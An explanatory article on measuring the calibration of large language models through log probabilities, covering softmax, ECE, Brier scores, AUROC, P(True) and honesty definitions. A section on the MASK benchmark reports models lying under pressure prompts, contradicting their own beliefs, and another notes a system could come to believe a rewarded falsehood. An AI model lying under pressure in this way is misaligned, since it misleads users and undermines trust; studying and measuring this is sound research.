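# Measuring the calibration of large language models with log probabilities: self-evaluation, evaluation and production

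## Log probabilities, calibration and the three settings in which it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers use these probabilities mainly to generate answers, but can also compare them with how often the answers are correct. A model is *calibrated* if, at every level of probability from near 0 to near 1, the probability it gives its answers matches the fraction that are correct. For example, if a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.7 to each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them should be correct.

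Researchers run this test in three settings. In *evaluation*, they take questions from a dataset with known answers and look at the probabilities the model gives to the answers the dataset supplies. In *production*, the model generates an answer freely, and they look at the probability with which it generated that answer. ("Production" here does not mean deploying a product.) In *self-evaluation*, the model reads one of its own answers and gives a probability that the answer is correct. These names are descriptive labels, not established terms. A model can do well in one setting and badly in another, partly because each setting measures a different probability.

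### From raw scores to the probability of an answer

The unit of text is the *token*, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real number, positive or negative, and a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, write it as

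$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

where $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $T$ is the *temperature*, usually 1 during training. The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the order of the logits. Dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

For example, a model is given the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with three lettered options, and the letters for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne get logits of 2.64, 1.61 and 0 (these and all later numbers about Australia are invented). At temperature 1, the exponentials are about 14, 5 and 1, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. (This ignores the rest of the vocabulary, which would take a small share of the probability.) At temperature 2, the same logits give 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The higher temperature keeps the options in the same order but considerably lowers the model's confidence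 in its top answer, while a temperature below 1 would raise it.

A probability therefore depends on the temperature, which the user can change, so it is hard to treat the probability as a fact about the model. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, since training adjusted the network's parameters at that value. Sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens before drawing one raise a similar problem, because they make a model's answers look more consistent than they would if drawn from its full distribution.

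A *token log probability* is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to one token, given all the text before it. It is 0 for a certain token and falls towards minus infinity as the token gets less likely; a probability of 0.70 has a natural logarithm of about −0.36, and 0.05 has one of about −3.0. Nothing of substance changes in moving from probabilities to their logarithms. The reason for doing it is the length of answers. An answer usually has several tokens, and by the chain rule of probability the probability of the whole is a product:

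$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid s, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}), \qquad \log P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid s, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the tokens of the answer. This product is the *sequence probability*. A product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, but the sum of their logarithms stays manageable. In an example from Keeling and Street, fifty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014 and a joint log probability of about −11.2.

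Suppose the model answers the Australian question in its own words, without the lettered options. Suppose also that "Can" has a probability of 0.50 as the first token, "berra" follows with a probability that rounds to 1.00, and the model ends its answer there with probability 0.80. The exact answer "Canberra" then has a sequence probability of 0.50 × 1.00 × 0.80 = 0.40. The log probabilities sum to −0.69 + 0 − 0.22 = −0.92 (with rounding), and the exponential of −0.92 is 0.40.

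Some researchers use an average instead of the product. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, take the exponential of the mean token log probability in an answer, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the fifty tokens at 0.8, this gives 0.8, while the product gives 0.000014. "The model's probability for its answer" could refer to either number, so it matters which one a study reports. Unlike the product, the average doesn't necessarily shrink as answers get longer, but it isn't the probability of any particular event.

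### One question, three settings

In the evaluation setting, the model sees the options and the researchers read the probability it assigns to each option's letter, such as 0.70 for Canberra, 0.25 for Sydney and 0.05 for Melbourne. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used this format in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, and considered it crucial that the model sees the options. They would not expect a calibrated response otherwise, because the model would divide the probability of a right answer among its paraphrases and more specific versions, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The letters also help because each option corresponds to a single token.

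In production the model is given no options, so its probability is divided among paraphrases. The exact string "Canberra" has probability 0.40. Longer answers that begin the same way ("Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory") have 0.10, and answers with other openings, such as "The capital is Canberra", have 0.15. Together, the phrasings that mean Canberra have probability 0.65. Nobody can list every phrasing, so researchers estimate such totals by sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's *semantic confidence*. Out of 100 sampled answers, about 65 would mean Canberra, give or take about five from sampling error. Counting by meaning instead of by string changes the result a great deal, and researchers have studied this closely in sampling experiments.

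For self-evaluation, the researchers put the question and a proposed answer, "Canberra", into a new prompt and ask the model whether the answer is true or false, again with lettered options. Kadavath and colleagues call the probability that the model assigns to the "true" option *P(True)*. In this example, *P(True)* is 0.80.

The four numbers for this one fact, 0.70, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.80, don't contradict each other because they measure different things. The 0.70 is Canberra's share of the probability among three cities, so it depends on which other cities are included. If Melbourne is removed and the other two logits stay the same, Canberra's share rises to 14/19, or 0.74. The 0.40 and the 0.65 are probabilities of writing certain texts, out of all the texts the model could write. The 0.80 is P(True) for a single candidate answer, and it comes from a separate prompt. If the researchers ask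 about "Sydney" in another prompt, they might get a P(True) of 0.30, and the two values would then add up to more than 1. That would be incoherent if both were degrees of belief about which single city is the capital, but it can happen because the softmax only makes probabilities add up to 1 within one prompt.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who studied classifiers of images and documents, define perfect calibration as

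$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted answer, $Y$ is the correct one and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence that goes with the prediction. In words: among all the cases where the confidence is $p$, the share of correct predictions is $p$. A hundred predictions at 0.8 should include about 80 correct ones.

Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, so a single question cannot show whether a model is calibrated. The model gave a probability of 0.70 to Canberra, which is the correct capital of Australia. That result is consistent with a calibrated model, but also with a model whose answers at 0.70 are correct 95% of the time, or 40% of the time. A wrong answer would also have been consistent with all three. Measuring the gap between confidence and outcome on this one question would not help, because the outcome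 is either 1 or 0, and a confidence of 0.70 is therefore always off by 0.30 or 0.70, even in a perfectly calibrated model.

This also means that several different numbers for the same question can all be calibrated. The 0.70 from the lettered format is grouped with other answers that got 0.70 in that format, and the P(True) of 0.80 is grouped with other answers whose P(True) was 0.80. It is possible for 70% of the first group and 80% of the second to be correct. Similarly, one weather forecaster might give a 30% chance of rain every day of the year, another might say 10% on some days and 60% on others, and both can be calibrated over the same year. Disagreement between settings on one question therefore doesn't show that either is miscalibrated.

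Because confidence is continuous, hardly any two answers in real data have exactly the same value, so there is no group at exactly 0.70 to count. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point based on five answers looks the same as one based on five thousand.

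*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its confidence takes only three values.

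| Confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.05 + 0.00 + 0.04 = 0.09. The model is overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when its confidence is low, but ECE does not distinguish between the two. The largest gap, 0.20, is the *maximum calibration error*, which Guo and colleagues recommend for uses where the worst case matters more than the average.

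ECE depends on how the bins are drawn. If all 100 questions go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.74 and the accuracy 0.73, so the ECE drops to 0.01 because the overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out. The same thing can happen unnoticed inside any bin that is too wide, while a bin that is too narrow may hold so few answers that its accuracy is mostly noise. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. If nearly all of a model's confidences lie above 0.9, most of the data fall into the top bin and the others are almost empty. Kadavath and colleagues sort the predictions and divide them into ten bins of equal size, so the ECE is the plain average of the ten gaps. These bins are narrow where the data are dense, but may cover a wide range of confidence where the data are sparse.

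Researchers must also choose which predictions to count. The Australian question could contribute three points (0.70 for the correct option, 0.25 and 0.05 for the incorrect ones) or only the top one. Kadavath and colleagues use every option for their diagrams but only the top option for their ECE, to match other studies, and they note that using only the top option makes the ECE larger. A model with an ECE of 0.05 in one study may therefore not be better calibrated than a model with an ECE of 0.08 in another.

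### Why a calibrated score can be useless

The model answered 73 of the 100 questions above correctly. If we replaced each of its confidences with 0.73, all the answers would fall in one bin with an average confidence and accuracy of 0.73, so the ECE would be exactly 0. The confidences would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because correct and incorrect answers would have the same confidence.

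Calibration does not measure *discrimination*, the degree to which a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers that pass a threshold against the share of incorrect answers that pass it, as the threshold moves. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1, while chance and the constant 0.73 both get 0.5. The three-valued confidence in the table gets about 0.60.

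AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A score of 0.51 for every correct answer and 0.49 for every incorrect one would have an AUROC of 1 and, with the two groups in separate bins, an ECE of 0.49. A study that reports only one of these measures therefore leaves out either calibration or how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

The *Brier score* responds to both. It is the mean squared difference between confidence $p_i$ and outcome $c_i$, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

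$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and giving 0.5 to everything earns 0.25. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being correct, the expected score for a confidence $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$. Nobody can improve an expected Brier score by shading the probability up or down. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

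$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

As Alves and Vermeersch set it out, with $\bar{y}$ for the overall share of correct answers,

$$\text{reliability error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_m |B_m|\,(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m))^2$$

$$\text{resolution} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_m |B_m|\,(\text{acc}(B_m) - \bar{y})^2, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

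The reliability error is the calibration gap again, squared this time. Resolution is large when accuracy differs a lot from bin to bin, which is to say when the score sorts good answers from bad. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers were correct, and no choice of confidence can alter it. (The equation is exact when every answer in a bin has the same confidence, as in the table, and approximate otherwise.)

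For the table, the reliability error is 0.013, the resolution is 0.006 and the uncertainty is 0.197, which gives a Brier score of 0.204. A constant confidence of 0.73 has no reliability error and no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.197, which is lower and therefore better. The model's confidences carried some information, but their miscalibration raised the Brier score by more than that information lowered it. The miscalibration is easy to correct in this case: relabelling 0.90 as 0.80 and 0.40 as 0.60 removes the reliability error and lowers the Brier score to 0.191. The AUROC stays at 0.60, as it would under any relabelling that preserves the order of the answers.

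Something close to the useless case occurs in real data. Alves and Vermeersch tested the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small open model, on 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a passage supplied with the question. About 81% of its answers were correct. They also had the model write out a probability that its own answer was right. This *stated confidence* is generated text, not a number read from the log probabilities. Its ECE of 0.07 looks good, but its AUROC was 0.57, barely above chance. The average log probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.80. A classifier they trained on the network's internal activations had the worst ECE of the three, 0.22, and the best AUROC, 0.88.

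Suppose a company wants to release answers without human review, as long as 95% of the released answers are correct. It could release 62% of the answers using the classifier's scores, 15% using the log probability, and none using the stated confidence. A simple order-preserving rescaling then reduced the classifier's ECE to 0.006. These results come from one small model and mostly one kind of question, so they are weak evidence about which score is best in general. The conclusion about ECE still holds because it follows from the formulas.

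### From the probability of text to confidence in a claim

During training, a language model incurs a penalty for each token equal to the negative log probability it gave that token. The sum of these penalties is the *negative log-likelihood*, and Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that its expected value is lowest exactly when the model's distribution matches the true one. For a model trained only to predict existing text, the true distribution is that of tokens in the text, so its log probabilities estimate how likely each token is to come next in such text. If 30% of the relevant sentences on the internet named Sydney as the capital of Australia, an ideal predictor of those sentences would correctly give Sydney a probability of 0.30, even though the capital is Canberra.

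Log probabilities give a model's probabilities over text. Reading them as confidence in a claim takes a further assumption, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. They consider several candidates, which can give different confidence levels for the same output. Suppose a model is asked "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and gives 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to other affirmations such as "Sure", 0.15 to "No" and its equivalents, and 0.25 to everything else. If confidence is the probability of "Yes", it is 0.50. That seems arbitrary, since "Sure" means the same, and adding up all the affirmations gives 0.60. But 0.25 of the probability went to tokens that are neither a yes nor a no (Keeling and Street mention "triangle" and "Basingstoke"), so perhaps only the affirmations and denials should count, which gives 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

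Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, defend that last ratio, assent divided by assent plus dissent, as a model's degree of belief. Keeling and Street reject it because "probably" and "unsure" express attitudes to the claim other than yes or no, so they can't be dismissed as noise, and there is no obvious way to merge a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into a single figure. Hofweber and colleagues leave such expressions out on purpose. On their view, "I am quite sure that p" combines an assent to p with a comment on the speaker's own state. They want to be able to check whether the comment fits the degree of belief, which is impossible if the comment was used to calculate it.

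That seems a reasonable answer to the objection about "probably", but it doesn't address another objection from Keeling and Street. A model can give different probabilities to questions that mean the same thing, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight ...", so any principle that fixes one wording has to privilege it over the rest. The ratio Hofweber and colleagues propose uses the wording "Is it the case that p?". They also limit their claim, because a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs at all, since nothing in its training makes truth the standard for its internal states, and because the ratio would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

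We can measure calibration without choosing between the 0.50, the 0.60 and the 0.80. We can take any of the three, compute the same measure for a few thousand other questions and compare the results with the share of correct answers. Keeling and Street observe that an engineer who only wants a usable warning signal doesn't need the number to reflect anything like a belief. The bridge principle becomes necessary when someone claims that the model *is* 80% confident that Canberra is the capital, and that a different answer would have misrepresented its view.

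## Why calibration is counted as part of honesty

Researchers who study honesty need more than a useful score. They want to know whether a model conveys what it takes to be true and how sure it is. Their case for measuring calibration has three steps:

1. An honest speaker conveys how sure it is, so it doesn't present a guess as a fact.
2. To do this reliably, it needs an internal confidence that tracks how often it is right.
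3. Researchers can read log probabilities from a model and compare them with outcomes, which makes them a candidate for that internal confidence.

The demand that a model convey its uncertainty goes back at least to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed that AI assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that an honest assistant should give accurate information, be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and express its uncertainty without misleading anyone. Imitating a humble expert's answers is not enough, they added, because the assistant must be honest about its own knowledge and abilities. For example, it would be dishonest for a model to imply that it can book a flight just because the people in its training text could. Kadavath and colleagues argued that an honest system must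 evaluate its own confidence accurately, which requires it to recognise what it does and doesn't know. They use "honesty" as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness.

Other researchers use the word more narrowly. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of a system, each of which must hold for every statement $S$:

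$$\text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

$$\text{Undeluded: } \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

$$\text{Truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful. Evans and colleagues define honesty without mentioning calibration, which they list under a looser ideal called broad truthfulness, along with not using true statements to mislead. By their definition, a sincerely overconfident model is honest.

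Calibration fits into this scheme if we replace belief with degrees of confidence. Being undeluded then means having well-calibrated internal confidence, and being honest means reporting that confidence faithfully. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish self-knowledge from self-expression in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*. They require both of an honest model and put calibration under self-knowledge.

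Whether calibration is part of honesty is partly a matter of definition, but the definition affects what an "honesty" score measures. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) define honesty alignment as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing calibrated confidence. They train a small add-on that predicts, before the model answers, how likely the answer is to be correct. The model's original parameters stay frozen, so by this definition a model can become more honest without changing any of its answers.

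### Calibrated probabilities behind a flat assertion

A model might give Canberra a probability of 0.70 and write "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The reader doesn't see the 0.70. Even if the model is calibrated, about 30% of the statements it makes at that probability will be false, and the reader can't tell from the text which ones they are. Li and colleagues report that current models almost always use a confident tone, even when they make errors.

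Evans and colleagues suggest that a statement more than 50% likely to be true can still be unacceptable if its phrasing conveys far more confidence than is warranted. They would object to the unqualified claim that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, but would allow a version that notes the disagreement about the evidence. Caveats on every sentence would be irritating, though, and they point out that occasional caveats better show which statements are unusually uncertain.

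Sampling makes the problem worse. Suppose a calibrated model gives 0.70 to Canberra and 0.30 to Sydney and draws its answer from that distribution. It will answer Sydney 30% of the time. Over many questions with the same split, it will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), compared with 70% if it always gave its top answer.

Lowering the temperature towards 0 fixes this, but the model then gives the same answer every time, so the frequency of its answers no longer conveys any uncertainty. The model can't both spread its answers in proportion to its confidence and avoid asserting answers it assigns a low probability. It can avoid this trade-off by stating its uncertainty in the text, for example by writing "probably Canberra".

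The sampled "Sydney" seems better described as what Evans and colleagues call a *negligent falsehood* than as a lie, since nothing selected it in order to deceive. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. A model that assigns Canberra a probability of 0.70 has the information it needs to avoid asserting Sydney.

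### Models that contradict their own beliefs

A model may also assert something false when its answers elsewhere indicate that it has the right information. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with about 1,500 examples. Each pairs a factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, with a *pressure prompt* that gives the model a reason to make a false statement about it. The prompts ask for things like press statements and grant proposals, which someone could plausibly use to deceive an audience.

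The researchers also ask the model about the proposition three times without any pressure. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions. They treat a consistent set of answers as the model's belief. Another language model then extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares them. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the example counts as a lie. A separate comparison with the facts gives an accuracy score, so a model can be wrong without lying. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result in 86.4% of cases.

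Ren and colleagues found that Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to score higher on accuracy but lower on honesty. The rank correlation with training computation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

Part of the negative correlation of −0.60 could come from how the benchmark counts lies. It doesn't count a lie when a model has no consistent belief, and smaller models have consistent beliefs less often, so they have fewer opportunities to lie. This doesn't affect the more basic finding that models with high accuracy often contradict themselves under pressure.

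Later models do much better on MASK, at least by Anthropic's own figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4% in the original study, though the test conditions may have differed. Mashable's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) gives Anthropic's results as 91.7% for Opus 4.7, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for the older Opus 4.5. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of an Anthropic system card, also lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

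Honesty on this test can also change without new training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment that raised the MASK score of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by altering its internal activations while it generated text. This gain is hard to explain if the model originally scored low because it lacked knowledge.

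*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that MASK undercounts deception, because a model may lie about something other than the one proposition under test. When the researchers had a language model read whole transcripts, it often found lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest. They consider this less serious for comparing models, since the differences should still be visible.

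It is also unclear how far the scores carry over to other situations. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with their success at deception in a multi-step social game and found no statistically significant relationship. This is weak evidence either way because the sample is small and the game is so different from MASK, and the researchers present it only as exploratory.

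MASK's most important limitation for the argument about calibration is that it treats belief as all or nothing. A model that independently draws Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30% of the time would give the same answer to three questions with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37. In the other 63% of cases, the benchmark would record no belief and could not record a lie. Ren and colleagues also deliberately exclude lies of omission, so a model that always asserted its top answer and never mentioned its uncertainty could get a perfect honesty score.

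A calibration test has the opposite weakness. It can detect overconfidence, but if the researchers ask their questions neutrally, they learn nothing about what the model will assert under pressure. Reading the log probabilities of the lie itself wouldn't help either, because a pressure prompt can make a false sentence very probable for reasons unrelated to its truth.

### Uncertainty about wordings and uncertainty about claims

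In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans object to treating the log probabilities of a model like GPT-3 as its confidence in a claim, because they represent uncertainty over tokens, meaning ways of expressing the claim. Each paraphrase of a claim may have a low probability even when the model never produces a competing claim. They note that someone who thinks a vaccine will probably work is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the word "vaccine". Ni and colleagues make the related objection that in free-form answers, tokens irrelevant to the meaning can dominate the probability.

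One reply is to group sampled answers by meaning, which raised the probability of Canberra from 0.40 to 0.65 in the Australian example. Lin and colleagues accept that adding up paraphrases is sometimes feasible, but note that the set of paraphrases for a complex claim is very large and hard to define. The other reply is to use P(True), which avoids the problem because the claim is already in the prompt and the model only chooses between two options. The probability is still attached to a token, but the token is now a verdict on whether the claim is true.

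These replies answer the objection about wording, but they don't show that the probability is about whether the answer is true. A perfect predictor of text reproduces common errors, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital, as often as people write them, and adding up the probabilities of paraphrases doesn't change that. P(True) at least comes from asking the model directly whether an answer is correct, though a model trained only on text might answer that question too by predicting what people would write.

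Lin and colleagues' solution was to train GPT-3 to write out its confidence along with its answers to arithmetic problems. The stated confidences were reasonably well calibrated, even on types of question different from those in training. The researchers also trained the model to express its uncertainty through its log probabilities, and this calibration carried over to new question types too. Their objection therefore seems to apply to the log probability of an answer's wording, not to every confidence read from a model's log probabilities.

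### A prerequisite and not a proof

A model that states well-calibrated confidences might still not be reporting its own state. Lin and colleagues define an honest model as one that can communicate everything it represents internally and won't misrepresent it. They note that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it doesn't share. Askell and colleagues had a similar worry about the humble expert.

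Lin and colleagues think this is unlikely for their own model, because its abilities are so different from a person's. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on simple multiplication, so confidences copied from people would have been wrong for it. They also found that the model's internal representations of its correct and incorrect answers were reasonably well separated before the training. They describe the evidence as tentative, but it suggests that the training taught GPT-3 to report something it already represented.

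The modest case for counting calibration as part of honesty is that one part of honesty requires it. If a model's internal confidence is badly calibrated, even a faithful report of it will mislead people about how far to trust the answer. Good calibration doesn't establish honesty, because the model may still report its confidence unfaithfully or not at all. Nor does poor calibration establish dishonesty, since a model may be sincerely wrong about its own reliability.

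Evans and colleagues also give a reason to test calibration as well as agreement between statements and beliefs. If training rewards a system both for making a certain false statement and for never contradicting its beliefs, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the statement. It would then pass a test of honesty in the narrow sense, because its statement and belief agree. A test that compares its confidence with the facts could reveal the problem, if someone knows the facts.

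Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, bring the two sides together by treating calibration as faithful self-description. In their formulation, a model states the probability $q$ that it will answer a particular question correctly, and then researchers sample $N$ answers to that question. With $a_i = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, they score how well $q$ matches

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i$$

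If a model states a 0.80 probability of answering a question correctly, and 11 of its 20 answers to that question are correct, it has overstated its reliability. Repeating the question gives a frequency of correct answers to compare with the stated probability, so this test can show an error on a single question, while calibration is measured over a group of questions.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't compute $a_i$ for itself. Unlike most of the other kinds of self-consistency they discuss, this one needs an outside source of truth, because the stated probability combines a prediction about which answers the model will give with a judgement about which of them are right. A model that always answers "Sydney" could predict its own answers perfectly and still be wrong about its accuracy.

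Ni and colleagues' results suggest that a small amount of outside information can be enough. They first trained their add-on to predict how often a model's sampled answers agreed in meaning with its main answer, which requires no answer key. They then trained it on 1,000 questions labelled for correctness, and it reached about 98% of the performance they obtained with more than 560,000 labels. They tested three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on factual questions, so the result may not hold for larger models or other tasks.

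## Theory: what training on next tokens implies for calibration

A base model learns only to predict the next token of existing text, and it is never told how confident to be. The penalty that developers minimise during training still gives a mathematical reason to expect its probabilities to be roughly calibrated. The same mathematics implies that such a model will sometimes assert falsehoods.

### The cost of being 70% sure and right 60% of the time

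The training penalty, the negative log-likelihood, is also known as *cross-entropy loss*. Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers each, gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 every time, and is right on 60% of them. Its loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 when it is right and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 when it is wrong, so its average loss is

$$0.6 \times 0.357 + 0.4 \times 1.204 = 0.696 \text{ nats}$$

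If the model lowered its probability to 0.6 on all these questions, its average loss would fall to 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673. That is 0.023 nats less per question (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and the model would not have learned anything new about the questions. No other probability gives a lower average loss; 0.5, for example, gives 0.693.

Statisticians call a loss *proper* if predicting an event's true probability gives the lowest expected loss. The log loss used in next-token training and the Brier score are both proper. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that training on a proper loss doesn't guarantee a calibrated model. The true probabilities minimise the loss and are calibrated, but real training searches a restricted family of models that probably doesn't contain them.

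Their counterexample is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. Half the data points belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, the true probability of class 1 is 0.5. The fitted curve has to rise gradually, so its predictions are too far from 0.5 near the edges of the overlap. Logistic regression could instead predict 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated, but that prediction has a higher loss, so minimising the loss produces the miscalibrated curve.

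Błasiok and colleagues then identify a condition that does guarantee calibration. They consider rules that change a model's outputs, such as "whenever the prediction is 0.7, make it 0.6". For a loss that only the true probability minimises, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such rule can lower its expected loss. The proof generalises the worked example. If the model is right 60% of the time when it predicts 0.7, the rule above lowers the loss. If every prediction already matches the frequency with which the model is right, any rule moves some predictions away from those frequencies and can't lower the loss. The model doesn't have to be accurate to meet this condition.

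Logistic regression fails because it can't compute the replacement rule it needs. A neural network can compute many simple rules with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a well-trained network has already achieved the reductions in loss that those rules offer. Requiring this for every conceivable rule would be unrealistic, so they consider only gradual adjustments. For the squared loss, they prove that the square of a smoothed calibration error is at most the largest reduction in loss that a gradual adjustment could achieve. If no such adjustment can reduce the loss by more than 0.0001, the smoothed error is at most 0.01.

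This argument concerns the loss on new data. The earlier image classifiers that Guo and colleagues found to be poorly calibrated fitted their small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Many language models are trained on each piece of text only once, which keeps their training loss close to their loss on new text.

### From tokens to meanings

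When the answer is a single letter, the argument applies directly, because the probability of the answer is one of the network's outputs. The calibration of semantic confidence is harder to explain, because semantic confidence depends on the meanings of many freely written answers and the network doesn't output it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism by which it could still become calibrated.

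They start with a *collapsing function* $B$, which takes a question $x$ and an answer text $z$ and returns a class. It would put "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" in the same class. The probability of class $k$ is the total probability of the texts in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The semantic confidence is the largest of these totals.

Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on many questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every phrasing of that answer by 6/7, and of every other text by 4/3, would change the totals from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4. When the text in the data is a phrasing of the most common answer, its log probability falls by ln(7/6) = 0.154. Otherwise, it rises by ln(4/3) = 0.288. The average gain is 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 = 0.023 nats, the same as in the case with two outcomes.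 This gain doesn't depend on how the answers are phrased, so a loss computed token by token can favour calibrated meanings even though nobody defined "meaning" during training.

More generally, the adjustment multiplies the weight of every text in the top class by $e^\tau$ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The value of $\tau$ can depend on the semantic confidence. For questions with confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the average loss changes by

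$$\Delta L(\tau) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

The slope of this curve at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. The curve is convex, so making no adjustment is the best choice exactly when $c = a$.

Nakkiran and colleagues call a model *locally loss-optimal* if no adjustment in a given family can lower its loss. In Theorem 7, they prove that a model is locally loss-optimal for the adjustments just described if and only if its semantic confidence is calibrated. This holds for every model, every collapsing function and every distribution of questions and answers. The theorem doesn't establish that any actual model is locally loss-optimal. For that, they rely on two further steps, which they conjecture and support with proofs of weaker claims.

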